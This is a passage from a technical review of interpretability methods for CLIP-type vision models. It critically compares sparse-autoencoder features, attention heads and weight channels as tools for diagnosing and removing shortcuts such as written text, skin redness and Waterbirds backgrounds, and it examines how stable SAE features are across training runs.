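| ImageNet-100-Text-D | 57.7% | 70.1% | 71.4% | 75.3% | 76.7% |

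The reported gain of up to 46.9% is in percentage points. It comes from ViT-H/14 on Disentangling, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. The confidence interval for that gain is 39.4 to 54.4 points. At the low end, ViT-L/14 gained 4.5 to 6.4 points on PAINT, too little to rule out chance with 110 images.

The table's comparison with earlier methods is less certain than it looks. On Disentangling, several of the new method's accuracies are possible with 160 test images but not with 180, and the reverse is true of several accuracies for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify. PAINT, the other small benchmark, has a similar mismatch, so the methods do not seem to have been tested on exactly the same images. On the larger RTA-100, the new method leads Dyslexify by about four points, or by about two using the results that Hufe and colleagues published themselves. Most of this lead comes from the larger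 models. On ViT-L/14, Dyslexify did better on three of the four benchmarks.

According to the abstract, accuracy on ordinary images falls by up to 1%, which holds for the average over models, but ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points when heads were chosen by clarity. Liu and colleagues reduce the loss with an adaptive version that suppresses a head only if its output for the current image is unusually large compared with its output for images without text. This reduced the loss for ViT-bigG/14 to 0.4 points but gave up 4 to 9 points of accuracy on the three benchmarks with real objects.

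The choice of heads to suppress clearly matters. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set chosen by clarity. On images with added text, the average effect of suppressing the random sets ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. On ordinary images, the average loss was 4 to 12 points. The heads chosen by clarity did better than the best random set in every model, although by only 0.2 points for ViT-bigG/14.

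### Does the dictionary need to separate the heads?

Liu and colleagues argue that the individual head is the right unit of analysis, and cite one experiment as their main evidence. They trained a second transcoder of the same size with a single encoder for all heads, and assigned each feature to the head it drew on most. The table shows how well each method ranked the heads by measured effect. The last column gives the gain in accuracy from suppressing the selected heads together, where they measured it.

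| How the heads were ranked | Rank correlation, ViT-B/16 | Rank correlation, ViT-H/14 | Gain in points (B/16, H/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, one encoder per head | 0.712 | 0.404 | 19.1, 14.9 |
| Clarity, one encoder for all heads | 0.494 | 0.116 | not measured |
| nTAS, one encoder per head | 0.569 | 0.350 | 12.5, 15.3 |
| nTAS, one encoder for all heads | 0.576 | 0.340 | 14.4, 17.6 |
| Text attribution without a dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 | not measured |

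For nTAS, separating the heads made no real difference to the ranking, and the undivided dictionary produced slightly larger gains and reconstructed the attention output better. Gradients computed on each head without a dictionary ranked the heads better than nTAS did. Only clarity needs separate encoders. This makes them useful to someone who has no images with added text, but that is a much narrower result than the paper's main claim.

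*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, applies the attribution formula to random directions in each head's output, without a trained dictionary. The paper reports that suppressing the heads found this way outperformed both Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify. If random directions are enough, a sparse dictionary is probably not needed to find the text heads.

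### Features or heads

No published comparison shows whether removing features or removing heads works better. Joseph and colleagues gained 4 to 25 points by removing features from ViT-B/32, and Hufe and colleagues gained 12 to 31 points on the same three benchmarks by removing heads from ViT-B. But the second model cuts images into smaller patches and had a different original accuracy. Liu and colleagues left the feature method out of their comparison because they could not get its code. They still suggest that steering with SAE features can at best roughly match Defense-Prefix, but one experiment on one layer of one model can't establish that limit.

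Heads are the better choice for blocking text in general, because there are few of them and cutting them off stops the text before later layers can mix it with everything else. But they are poor for explaining a single prediction, because text heads reveal little about which text is present. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled characters, nTAS ranked the heads similarly (the rank correlation was 0.98 for ViT-B/16 and 0.79 for ViT-H/14). In ViT-B/16, even a blank border gave a fairly good ranking, so some of its supposed text heads may respond to borders.

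Features can be much more specific than heads. When the images contained 100 different words, 69% of the text features in layer 11 of ViT-B/16 had the same word on at least half of their ten top images. A contribution score for such a feature could show that the written word "pizza" raised the score for "pizza", whereas a head could only show that some lettering was involved. For diagnosis, it therefore seems best to start with the feature and then find the heads that supply it. Giving each head its own encoder makes the second step easy, which is a better argument for that design than its performance as a defence. In the undivided dictionary, the most important head supplied only 10% to 14% of a typical feature.

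That low figure also supports the opposite view. If features naturally draw on many heads, a dictionary that forces each one into a single head may split a real unit into pieces. The poorer reconstruction fits this explanation, though the stricter design could also cause it.

### When the text is the evidence

Text is often the best evidence of what an image shows. A medicine bottle, for example, may be impossible to identify without its label. Hufe and colleagues measured how their repair affects accuracy on IIIT5K, a benchmark in which the model picks the word shown in an image from a list. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% with the shorter lists, and losses across the five models ranged from about 8 to 30 points. They advise against using the repaired models wherever reading text is useful.

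Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same trade-off but did not measure it. Their small losses on ordinary images don't show that the model can still read, because recognising the classes of ImageNet-100 rarely requires reading. The adaptive version doesn't solve the problem either, because it suppresses the heads only when an image contains text, which is when a reading task needs them.

The loss may be smaller in systems that pass CLIP's patch tokens to a language model, but the protection is smaller too. Dyslexify changes only the class token, so information about the lettering can still reach the language model through the patch tokens. Liu and colleagues instead set the whole output of the text heads to zero in the image encoders of three such systems. For Gemma-3 12B, accuracy on the easier attacks rose from 49.9% to 52.3%, and in a separate run, zeroing random heads worked about as well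 as zeroing the selected ones. Results for InternVL3.5 hardly changed.

Removing all 495 of Joseph and colleagues' text features would presumably also make CLIP worse at reading text. A feature for the word "iPod" alone would make it possible to remove that word's effect on the picture of the apple without affecting other text. But the repair would have to be limited to that picture, because the word is good evidence when it appears on the box of an actual iPod.

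## Testing a diagnosis by changing the image or removing the feature

In Dreyer and colleagues' diagnosis of a skin lesion classifier, a feature for reddish colouring had one of the largest contribution scores. Colour, like written text, is easy to add to a photograph, so they checked the diagnosis by adding it.

### Reddening photographs of skin lesions

Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions. Its inputs are image embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for close-up photographs of skin lesions. The training data came from the public ISIC 2019 collection and consisted of 3,629 melanomas (80% of those in the collection) and 4,000 other lesions.

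Two of the features that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" responded to red and pink hues. Their mean contributions were 4.9% and 2.8%, but it is unclear what these are percentages of. They can't be simple shares of the output, because LayerNorm makes this classifier's output independent of the length of *z*, so the contribution scores add up to zero here too. The ranking still suggests that the classifier treats redness as evidence against melanoma. If so, it should diagnose fewer melanomas when the images are redder.

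To test this, the researchers doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum:

$$\text{red}' = \min(2 \cdot \text{red},\ 1)$$

| | Original images | Reddened images |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas classified correctly | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions classified correctly | 68.1% | 82.8% |

The classifier missed about 20 more melanomas in every 100 but raised fewer false alarms. The average of its accuracies on melanoma and non-melanoma images fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so the change mainly shifted answers from "melanoma" to "not melanoma", as predicted. If the change had only made the images harder to interpret, both accuracies would probably have fallen.

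### What else the reddening changed

Dreyer and colleagues describe the red hue as a background artefact, but their experiment can't show that the background was responsible because they reddened the whole image, including the lesion.

Dark lesions may even change more than the skin around them. Suppose a pale skin pixel has a red value of 0.8 and a dark brown lesion pixel has a red value of 0.3. Doubling the red values raises the skin by 0.2, to the maximum of 1.0, and the lesion by 0.3, to 0.6. The lesion becomes redder and less dark relative to the skin. Dark pigment is an important sign of many melanomas, so the model may have missed some of them because doubling weakened the evidence in the lesion itself.

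Two more edits would help settle this. With an outline of each lesion, one could redden only the surrounding skin, then only the lesion. Doubling the green values instead would show whether any strong colour change has a similar effect.

The experiment also tests the classifier's response to colour but not the role of the SAE features. The researchers could have tested the features by setting the red and pink ones to zero in the reddened images. If melanoma accuracy had then risen from 59.9% back towards 80.5%, this would have shown that reddening lowers accuracy through those features.

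### Retraining with random amounts of red

Dreyer and colleagues then made the classifier less dependent on redness. They compared non-melanoma images in which the red feature's activation was above 2.5 with others in which it was below 1.0 (the mean was 1.17). They subtracted the average embedding of the less red group from that of the redder group to get a direction *u* for redness. Using only non-melanoma images was sensible because *u* might otherwise have also captured differences between melanomas and other lesions.

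During training, they shifted the embeddings along this direction by a random amount:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\,u$$

Here *p* is a random number between 0 and 1, and α was 0.5 in the main experiment, so each shift is at most a quarter of the difference between the two groups.

Random shifts make redness a less reliable cue, so the classifier gains less from using it. The effect is easiest to calculate for a classifier with weights *w* that minimises squared error. Averaging over the random shifts gives

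$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w \cdot x')^2\big] = (y - w \cdot x)^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{12}\,(w \cdot u)^2$$

where *y* is the correct answer. The last term penalises the classifier's response to redness and nothing else. The researchers used logistic regression, which has a different loss, but small random shifts affect it in a similar way.

After retraining, reddening the images lowered melanoma accuracy by only 5.1 points (± 2.0), compared with 20.6 points (± 2.1) before. Larger values of α reduced the drop further. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, because the retraining changed only embeddings and never used a reddened photograph. The direction found using the SAE must therefore overlap with how real colour changes affect the embedding.

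The retraining changes only how one classifier uses CLIP's embeddings. The embeddings still contain redness information, so another classifier trained on them could learn the same shortcut.

### When redness is real evidence

Redness can be relevant to a melanoma diagnosis. Dreyer and colleagues point out that amelanotic melanoma, a form with little or no dark pigment, often looks pink or red. After retraining, the red feature counted as evidence for melanoma instead of against it. They consider this change valid if the feature responds specifically to the lesion.

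But the change of sign doesn't show that the classifier has learned to recognise amelanotic melanoma. The penalty pushes the classifier's response along *u* towards zero, but *u* is not identical to the red feature's direction, so a small response to the feature can remain, with either sign.

Redness can also be good evidence against melanoma, because some harmless lesions consist of blood vessels and are naturally red. In other images, the colour may come from irritated skin, the lighting or the camera. ISIC 2019 combines images from several sources. If one source has images with a reddish cast and few melanomas, redness will predict the diagnosis in this collection but not in a new clinic.

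A contribution score can't show whether the colour is medically relevant. A clinician would need to judge that by looking at the images that activate the feature most, preferably with a map of the patches responsible. Comparing the feature's activation on lesions with the same diagnosis from different sources would also help.

The right repair depends on this judgement. A classifier that ignores all redness may become worse at detecting amelanotic melanomas, and average accuracy would barely show it because these cases are a small minority. Anyone using such a repair should test it on them separately.

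### Removing features for backgrounds and hair colour

Backgrounds are harder to edit, so researchers often test background shortcuts by removing features from the network. Joseph and colleagues did this on two standard benchmarks, with SAEs for every layer of a ViT-B/32 CLIP model.

Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the misleading cue is whether the background shows water or land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. In this experiment, the task was to classify the faces as male or female, and the misleading cue was blond hair.

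Each benchmark has four groups, one for each combination of class and cue. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group, usually one where the cue suggests the wrong class, such as waterbirds on land.

Joseph and colleagues again selected features by activation rather than contribution, using the same rule as for written text. They selected a feature if its average activation was more than a threshold τ higher in training images with the cue than in those without it. They set the selected features to zero in one layer at a time.

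They chose τ on separate validation images in two ways. In the strict version, they picked the value with the best combination of overall and worst-group accuracy. In the relaxed version, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed a loss of up to 4% in the other groups. The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy across all layers and SAEs.

| What was removed | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
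|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.78% | 77.78% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| Selected SAE features | 81.11% | 86.67% | 24.61% | 36.60% |
| Selected neurons | 78.89% | 80.56% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| Random SAE features | 77.78% | 78.89% | 22.43% | 22.59% |

These percentages fit worst groups of 180 faces and 642 birds, which would mean that the strict version corrected six more faces and 14 more birds, and the relaxed version 16 more faces and 91 more birds. The strict CelebA result is the best of 58 combinations of layer and SAE, which makes a gain of six faces less impressive. But every layer had at least one SAE that improved worst-group accuracy, and removing random features had almost no effect, so the gain is probably not just luck.

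The strict gain on Waterbirds looks better in the main results than it was, because they combine figures from two different SAEs. They list a worst-group accuracy of 24.61% and an overall accuracy of 71.95%, which is about three points above the original model. The detailed results show that the SAE with 24.61% worst-group accuracy reached only 68.99% overall, barely above the original 68.81%. The SAE with 71.95% overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

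Even the relaxed result of 36.6% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Removing these features leaves most of the problem unsolved, whatever they represent.

### How fair the comparison with neurons is

Joseph and colleagues conclude that SAE features separate the cue from other information better than neurons do. This is plausible, since the images that most strongly activate the selected neurons show unrelated things, while those that most strongly activate the SAE features show blond hair or the right kind of background.

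However, the comparison favours the SAE in two ways. First, each layer has 768 neurons but 49,152 SAE features, and the researchers tried up to five SAEs per layer. Second, zero is a normal value for an SAE feature, but a neuron in the residual stream may have an average value far from zero. Setting such a neuron to zero can push the network into an unusual state instead of removing the cue. Replacing each neuron's value with its average would be a fairer test.

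### Why removing the features helped so little

A small gain could mean that the SAE features contain only part of the cue. A background fills most of the picture, so many patches and features carry information about it. Some of this information may also be in the SAE's reconstruction error, which remains when features are set to zero. If the features are removed in an early layer, later layers may recover the background from what is left.

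Joseph and colleagues suggest that spread-out cues such as backgrounds are best removed in early layers, and more local ones such as blond hair in later layers. The evidence for this is thin. For Waterbirds, the best layer was layer 2 under the strict version and layer 5 under the relaxed one, and only five of the twelve layers gave any strict improvement in the worst group.

Another explanation is that the rule selected the wrong features. In the Waterbirds training images, most waterbirds are on water, so features for waterbirds are also more active in images with water. Suppose the images contain equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds are on water, and a feature has an activation of 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird. Its average activation is 0.95 in images with water and 0.05 in images without. The difference is 0.90, almost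 as large as the 1 for a perfect water feature, even though this feature ignores the background.

Comparing images within each class, such as waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land, reveals the spurious feature. The bird feature has the same average activation in both groups, and only the background feature's average differs. Ranking features by contribution would not separate the two, because a good waterbird feature should also contribute strongly to "waterbird".

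Removing features for waterbirds would damage the model's ability to recognise them. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 14.2 points when the researchers accepted some loss in other groups, but by only 2.2 points under the strict version of the rule. This difference suggests that some features affect both the cue and the correct classification.

Low worst-group accuracy may not be entirely due to the background. If CLIP is biased toward the landbird prompt, it will misclassify many waterbirds on any background, and removing background features won't correct this bias. Testing the same bird on land and water backgrounds would isolate the background's effect.

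Training a new linear classifier to recognise the background after the removal can distinguish some of these explanations. If the classifier still succeeds, the removal was incomplete. If it fails but CLIP makes the same mistakes as before, the background was probably not the main cause.

### Turning a feature up

One can also increase a feature's activation and see how the prediction changes. Joseph and colleagues set one feature at a time to a high value in all patches and measured the effect on CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words. They call a feature steerable if the sum of the squared changes in these probabilities exceeds a threshold. In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested were steerable. About 100 of these moved all of the probability to a single word, such as "dragon".

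This is useful for checking a feature's name but is weak evidence about the cause of any real prediction. The researchers raised activations to 150, above which they saw no further change, but a real photograph may never activate the feature that strongly. They acknowledge that such values may be far outside what the network normally processes. At 150, a dragon feature can turn every prediction into "dragon" even if it had no effect on the original prediction for the image being diagnosed.

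The comparison between SAE features and neurons again depends on the number of each. Steering a quarter of the features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of the neurons, which is only 192, gave access to about 50. Per component tested, neurons gave access to more words, about 26 per 100 neurons compared with fewer than 5 per 100 features.

### Removing a direction instead of an activation

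Much larger gains are possible with SAE features than Joseph and colleagues achieved. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, removed features from CLIP's final image embedding. Their method, DIAL, works as follows:

1. Use CLIP itself to sort images by whether they show the cue, with a prompt that names it.
2. Score each SAE feature by the difference in its average activation between the two sets, multiplied by the cosine between its direction and the text embedding of the cue.
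3. Keep the features with the largest scores, and find the subspace that their directions span.
4. Subtract a fraction of the part of the embedding that lies in this subspace. The fraction ranged from 20% for ISIC skin images to 90% for Waterbirds.

When the fraction is large, the last step can remove more than setting activations to zero would. In an invented example, a water feature has the direction (1, 0), a beach feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and both have an activation of 2, so the embedding is (3.2, 1.6). Setting the water feature to zero leaves (1.2, 1.6), which still has a component of 1.2 in the water direction. Removing the whole direction leaves (0, 1.6).

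This helps if the remaining 1.2 comes from another background feature, but hurts if it comes from a feature for ducks. Yalavarthi and colleagues found that removing directions worked much better than zeroing activations, though they acknowledge that removing a direction can harm useful features with similar directions. It also makes the result harder to attribute to specific features, because the removed part may include contributions from features that nobody selected.

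On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 68.7% for ViT-L/14 and from 41.4% to 52.8% for ViT-B/32. On CelebA, hair colour was the target and gender was the misleading cue, the reverse of the task Joseph and colleagues used. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.4% to 85.2% for ViT-L/14.

In ISIC skin images, the cue was an imaging artefact. With BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model trained on biomedical images and text, worst-group accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.4%, while overall accuracy stayed near 70%. On chest X-rays for COVID-19, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.3%, which would be one more correct image in a group of 29.

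### Which images the removal applies to

Yalavarthi and colleagues remove the feature only when CLIP's prediction for an image disagrees with the average embedding of the predicted class or with the predictions for similar images. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 69.2% with this restriction and 51.6% without it.

Much of the improvement therefore depends on choosing images that CLIP has probably misclassified. In a task with two classes, anything that changes a wrong answer makes it right, even if the removed features did not cause the mistake. Removing random features from the same images would be a good control, but the researchers report no such test.

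Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of features matters too. Selecting features only by their similarity to the cue's name gave a worst-group accuracy of 50.3% on Waterbirds, while selecting them only by the difference in activation gave 68.9%, about the same as the full method. So a selection rule much like Joseph and colleagues' can work well when combined with a different way of removing features and choosing images.

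Another version, DIAL+, does not require knowing the cue in advance. It sets each feature to zero in turn and records whether CLIP's prediction changes. The features that most often change predictions among the suspicious images count as spurious. With ViT-L/14, this worked as well as naming the cue (69.2% on Waterbirds). With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy rose only from 41.4% to 42.3%, so the method can't be relied on to find an unknown shortcut.

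A method called Ideal Words also reduces the effect of the background, but without an SAE. It averages the text embeddings of prompts that combine a class with each possible cue, such as "a waterbird on land" and "a waterbird on water". In the same tests, it raised worst-group accuracy to 60.3% for ViT-B/32, better than DIAL, and to 64.2% for ViT-L/14. It is a good first option for someone who already knows the cue and only wants better predictions.

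### Attention heads

Gandelsman and colleagues described each attention head in CLIP by finding the texts that best matched its output, then removed the heads whose descriptions concerned backgrounds or locations. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, repeated this experiment on Waterbirds with a ViT-L/14 model, setting the heads' outputs to zero. Overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.8%, and worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 68.0%. This is a large effect for a method that needs no SAE. But a head that carries information about the background may also carry other information, which is lost when the head is removed.

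### Singular vectors of the weights

Gentile and colleagues divide each head into smaller parts using only its weights. An attention head decides which tokens to take information from, and a matrix *W* determines what information it passes on. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of separate channels:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i\,v_i^{\top}$$

Each channel reads information along the direction $u_i$ and writes it along the direction $v_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the channel's strength, so setting it to zero removes the channel and leaves the rest of the head unchanged. The last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 4 × 16 × 64 = 4,096 channels.

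To name a channel, the researchers approximated its output direction as a sum of a few text embeddings. They added one text at a time, preferring texts that matched the part of the direction not yet explained and were similar in meaning to those already chosen. For one channel, this produced the names "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island". The researchers then used a language model to identify, from the names, which channels concerned the background.

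Removing these channels raised overall accuracy on Waterbirds to 82.7% and worst-group accuracy to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random channels lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1%, so the choice of channels mattered. Worst-group accuracy was only 2.6 points higher than when whole heads were removed.

This method finds the channels without images, so an unusual set of example images can't distort their names. But the names depend on CLIP's own text encoder, so the encoder's errors can make them wrong. The method also only works if the user already suspects the background, because they have to tell the language model what to look for. Contribution scores for individual images are better for finding a cue that nobody has suspected.

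### Why the Waterbirds results are hard to compare

The table shows the main Waterbirds results together. All figures are percentages, and those from Joseph and colleagues are for the relaxed version.

| Study | Removed component | CLIP model | Worst group, before and after | Overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | SAE features in layer 5 | ViT-B/32 | 22.4 → 36.6 | 68.8 → 70.1 |
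| Yalavarthi and colleagues | Directions of SAE features | ViT-B/32 | 41.4 → 52.8 | 68.5 → 71.9 |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | Directions of SAE features | ViT-L/14 | 31.9 → 68.7 | 83.7 → 82.6 |
| Gentile and colleagues | Attention heads | ViT-L/14 | 47.9 → 68.0 | 73.5 → 81.8 |
| Gentile and colleagues | Singular vectors | ViT-L/14 | 47.9 → 70.6 | 73.5 → 82.7 |

These gains can't be used to rank the components. All the ViT-L/14 results are for a model trained on LAION-2B, but its worst-group accuracy before any removal is 31.9% in one study and 47.9% in the other, probably because the researchers used different prompts or versions of the test images. This 16-point difference is larger than some of the gains. Only the comparison between heads and singular vectors uses the same model and the same starting point.

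### Training the encoder not to use the background

All of these methods either leave CLIP's weights unchanged or delete some of them. Another option is to train the image encoder so that its predictions no longer depend on the cue. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests this on DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. The results may not hold for CLIP, but they show what can go wrong when a network changes during the repair.

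The researchers built a version of Waterbirds in which every training image showed either a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. The labels therefore could not teach the network to rely on the bird rather than the background. To find the direction that represents the background, they placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference between the two representations. This avoids selecting features that represent the birds themselves.

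During training, they penalised the network when its output depended on this direction. One version of the penalty is essentially the square of a contribution score:

$$\big[(\nabla s \cdot v)\,(z \cdot v)\big]^2$$

Here *s* is the network's output, *z* is its internal representation and *v* is the background direction. With penalties of this kind applied to the last layer, worst-group accuracy was between 93% and 97.7%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training.

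This worked best when the researchers kept updating the direction. When they penalised only the original one, the network gradually represented the background along a new direction. The same could happen when fine-tuning CLIP to reduce an SAE feature's contribution. The old feature's contribution would fall to zero, but CLIP might still use the cue in a form that the old SAE no longer detects.

Removing the cue from a middle layer during training can also be misleading, because a linear test on that layer can miss information that remains. Fel and colleagues used the erasure method LEACE, which gives images with water and images with land the same average representation. A new linear classifier trained on that layer could then barely identify the background (AUROC 0.59). A small non-linear network still identified it almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98), and linear classifiers could identify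 it again within two layers. Although the averages were equal, the representations still varied in different ways for the two backgrounds, and later layers could use this difference.

A fine-tuned model needs a test that does not depend on the features used to repair it. Fel and colleagues showed the network every test bird on both backgrounds to measure directly whether changing only the background still caused mistakes.

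## Whether a different sparse autoencoder would give the same diagnosis

A diagnosis such as "the water in the background raised the score" relies on a feature from one particular SAE. Another SAE trained on the same CLIP model, but with a larger dictionary or different random starting values, may divide the same information into different features. The flaw in CLIP would be the same, but the contribution scores and flags could change.

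### One cue in three dictionaries

In an invented example, a CLIP model scores a photograph of a duck on a lake against the prompt "waterbird". The image embedding has three perpendicular parts: a bird part of length 2, a water part of length 1, and a part of length 2 for everything else. The text embedding has a component of 0.6 in the bird direction and 0.8 in the water direction, so this model relies heavily on water. The score is 0.667. Under the formula for contribution scores, the water part contributes 0.193 and the bird part 0.104. Contributions add up to zero, so the remaining part contributes −0.296. The example also assumes that 80% of the waterbird photographs show water, and that water always contributes the same amount.

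A small dictionary may have a single feature for all water. That feature's average contribution over the "waterbird" class is high, so anyone who reads the class's top features will notice it. But when a landbird on a lake scores highly for "waterbird", the outlier rule doesn't flag the feature, because water is normal for the class and the feature's z-score is only 0.5.

A large dictionary may replace the general water feature with ten features for different kinds of water, such as lakes, surf and harbours, each active in 8% of the photographs. Researchers call this feature splitting. In the duck photograph, the lake feature contributes as much as the general water feature did. Its average over the class is a tenth of the general feature's, so it may drop out of the list of top features, but it is now rare enough for the outlier rule to flag it in the landbird photograph.

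In a dictionary with feature absorption, a waterbird feature's direction combines the bird part with the water part. The general water feature still exists, but it is active in only a few waterbird photographs, say 5%, because the waterbird feature alone can reconstruct both parts. The waterbird feature's contribution is the sum of the two parts' contributions, 0.296.

| | One water feature | Ten features for kinds of water | Water absorbed into a waterbird feature |
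|---|---|---|---|
| Water feature's contribution, duck on a lake | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Bird feature's contribution, duck on a lake | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.296 |
| Average contribution of each water feature over the class | 0.154 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| z-score of the water feature, landbird on a lake | 0.5 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

With absorption, a feature named for the correct object also encodes the shortcut, as the freight-car feature described earlier does with graffiti, so correct predictions look as if they were made for the right reason. The landbird photograph reveals the shortcut because the water feature should be active there and the waterbird feature inactive. Whether a diagnosis finds the shortcut therefore depends on the dictionary and on which photographs the researcher examines, even though CLIP itself is the same.

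### What changes with dictionary size

The best evidence on splitting comes from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They added single features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had captured information the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the added feature duplicated it.

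When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger SAE's features had no close counterpart in the smaller one, while the rest did. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.589, about twice the rise for the larger SAE (0.293). In a diagnosis, a cue without its own feature may therefore end up partly in the error term.

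Larger dictionaries also merge separate concepts into single features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active for each. If the dictionary instead has nine features, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. Training for sparsity therefore favours a "blue square" feature, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

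To test whether SAE features are combinations of simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. It rebuilt each direction from about four parts on average. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts including science, famous people and Germany. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, which means many features are not simple combinations of them.

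Training a top-k SAE on CLIP should also favor merging concepts that often appear together, such as ducks and water, because using one feature for both frees one of the 64 active features for something else. This is an inference from the training objective, and the GPT-2 results don't show how often such merging happens with images. However, Klotz and colleagues' experiments with edited bird photographs, described earlier, do show that dictionary size matters in CLIP.

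### Training the same SAE twice

Even with the same data and dictionary size, the features an SAE learns depend on the seed, which sets the random starting values and the order of the training data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on part of the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Top-k SAEs, the kind that Dreyer and colleagues use, depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

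Feature instability between training runs may be less of a problem for diagnosis than it sounds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as a particular spelling in text. However, groups of unstable features often covered a subspace that recurred across runs, though each run divided it into different features.

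If this holds for CLIP, the features with the largest contributions should usually be stable. But many shortcuts consist of rare surface details, and a particular watermark may be the visual equivalent of a particular spelling.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested stability in vision models, and compared what features do instead of just their directions. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each setting, sampled 128 features from each, and matched every sampled feature with one in each of the other four SAEs. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed one feature, ran the rest of the network and recorded the change in the output, then did the same with its match. If δ is the change from removing the original feature and δ′ the change from removing its match, the error is

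$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

summed over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the original change.

| Vision model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
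| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | not computed |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

Halving the dictionary size raised the share for layer 11 of DINOv2 from 41% to 70%, but this comparison was not planned, because Li had used the larger SAEs for that layer to develop the test. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or matched features with SAEs whose directions were random. The random directions are a weak control, because they are almost never close to a learned one.

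The SigLIP result is the most relevant because SigLIP is a close relative of CLIP. Overall, 41% of pairs passed, and 33% of features passed in all four other SAEs, compared with about 3% if pairs had passed independently. These features account for 80% of the passing pairs, so some features recur reliably while others rarely do. If a flagged feature has a passing match in a second SAE, it will probably have one in most others.

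### When two features count as the same

Two features can have almost the same direction and still differ in the images that activate them. Li shows that, before the signal passes through later layers, the error between two features is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine between their directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across image tokens, and *r* is the ratio of the sizes of their activations. With *c* = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and *r* = 1, the error is 0.29. This pair would fail, although both similarities look high.

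*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts features as shared only if the encoder rows and the feature directions give the same match and both cosines exceed 0.7. Li applied a similar threshold to both cosines. Of the 1,338 pairs that met it in SigLIP, 281 (21%) failed the removal test, as did 41% of those in layer 6 of DINOv2. Counts of shared features based on directions alone are therefore probably too high.

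Feature names are an even weaker guide. Li tried to name features after the objects they covered in annotated photographs, but more than nine in ten got no name. In SigLIP, both features had names in only 12 of the pairs that failed the test, and in all 12 the names matched. The sample is tiny, but it shows that two SAEs can each contain a "dog" feature whose removal has different effects.

Li also tried to reproduce each removal with several features of the other SAE instead of one, which should have helped if the other SAE had simply split the feature. For SigLIP, adding up to eight features raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,057 to 1,058, and a weighted sum of all the features raised it to 1,104. Simple splitting therefore explains few of the failures. This result is compatible with the recurring subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found, because two SAEs can cover the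 same subspace with features that are active in different images. Removing all the features that cover the subspace may then have the same effect in both SAEs, even if no single removal does.

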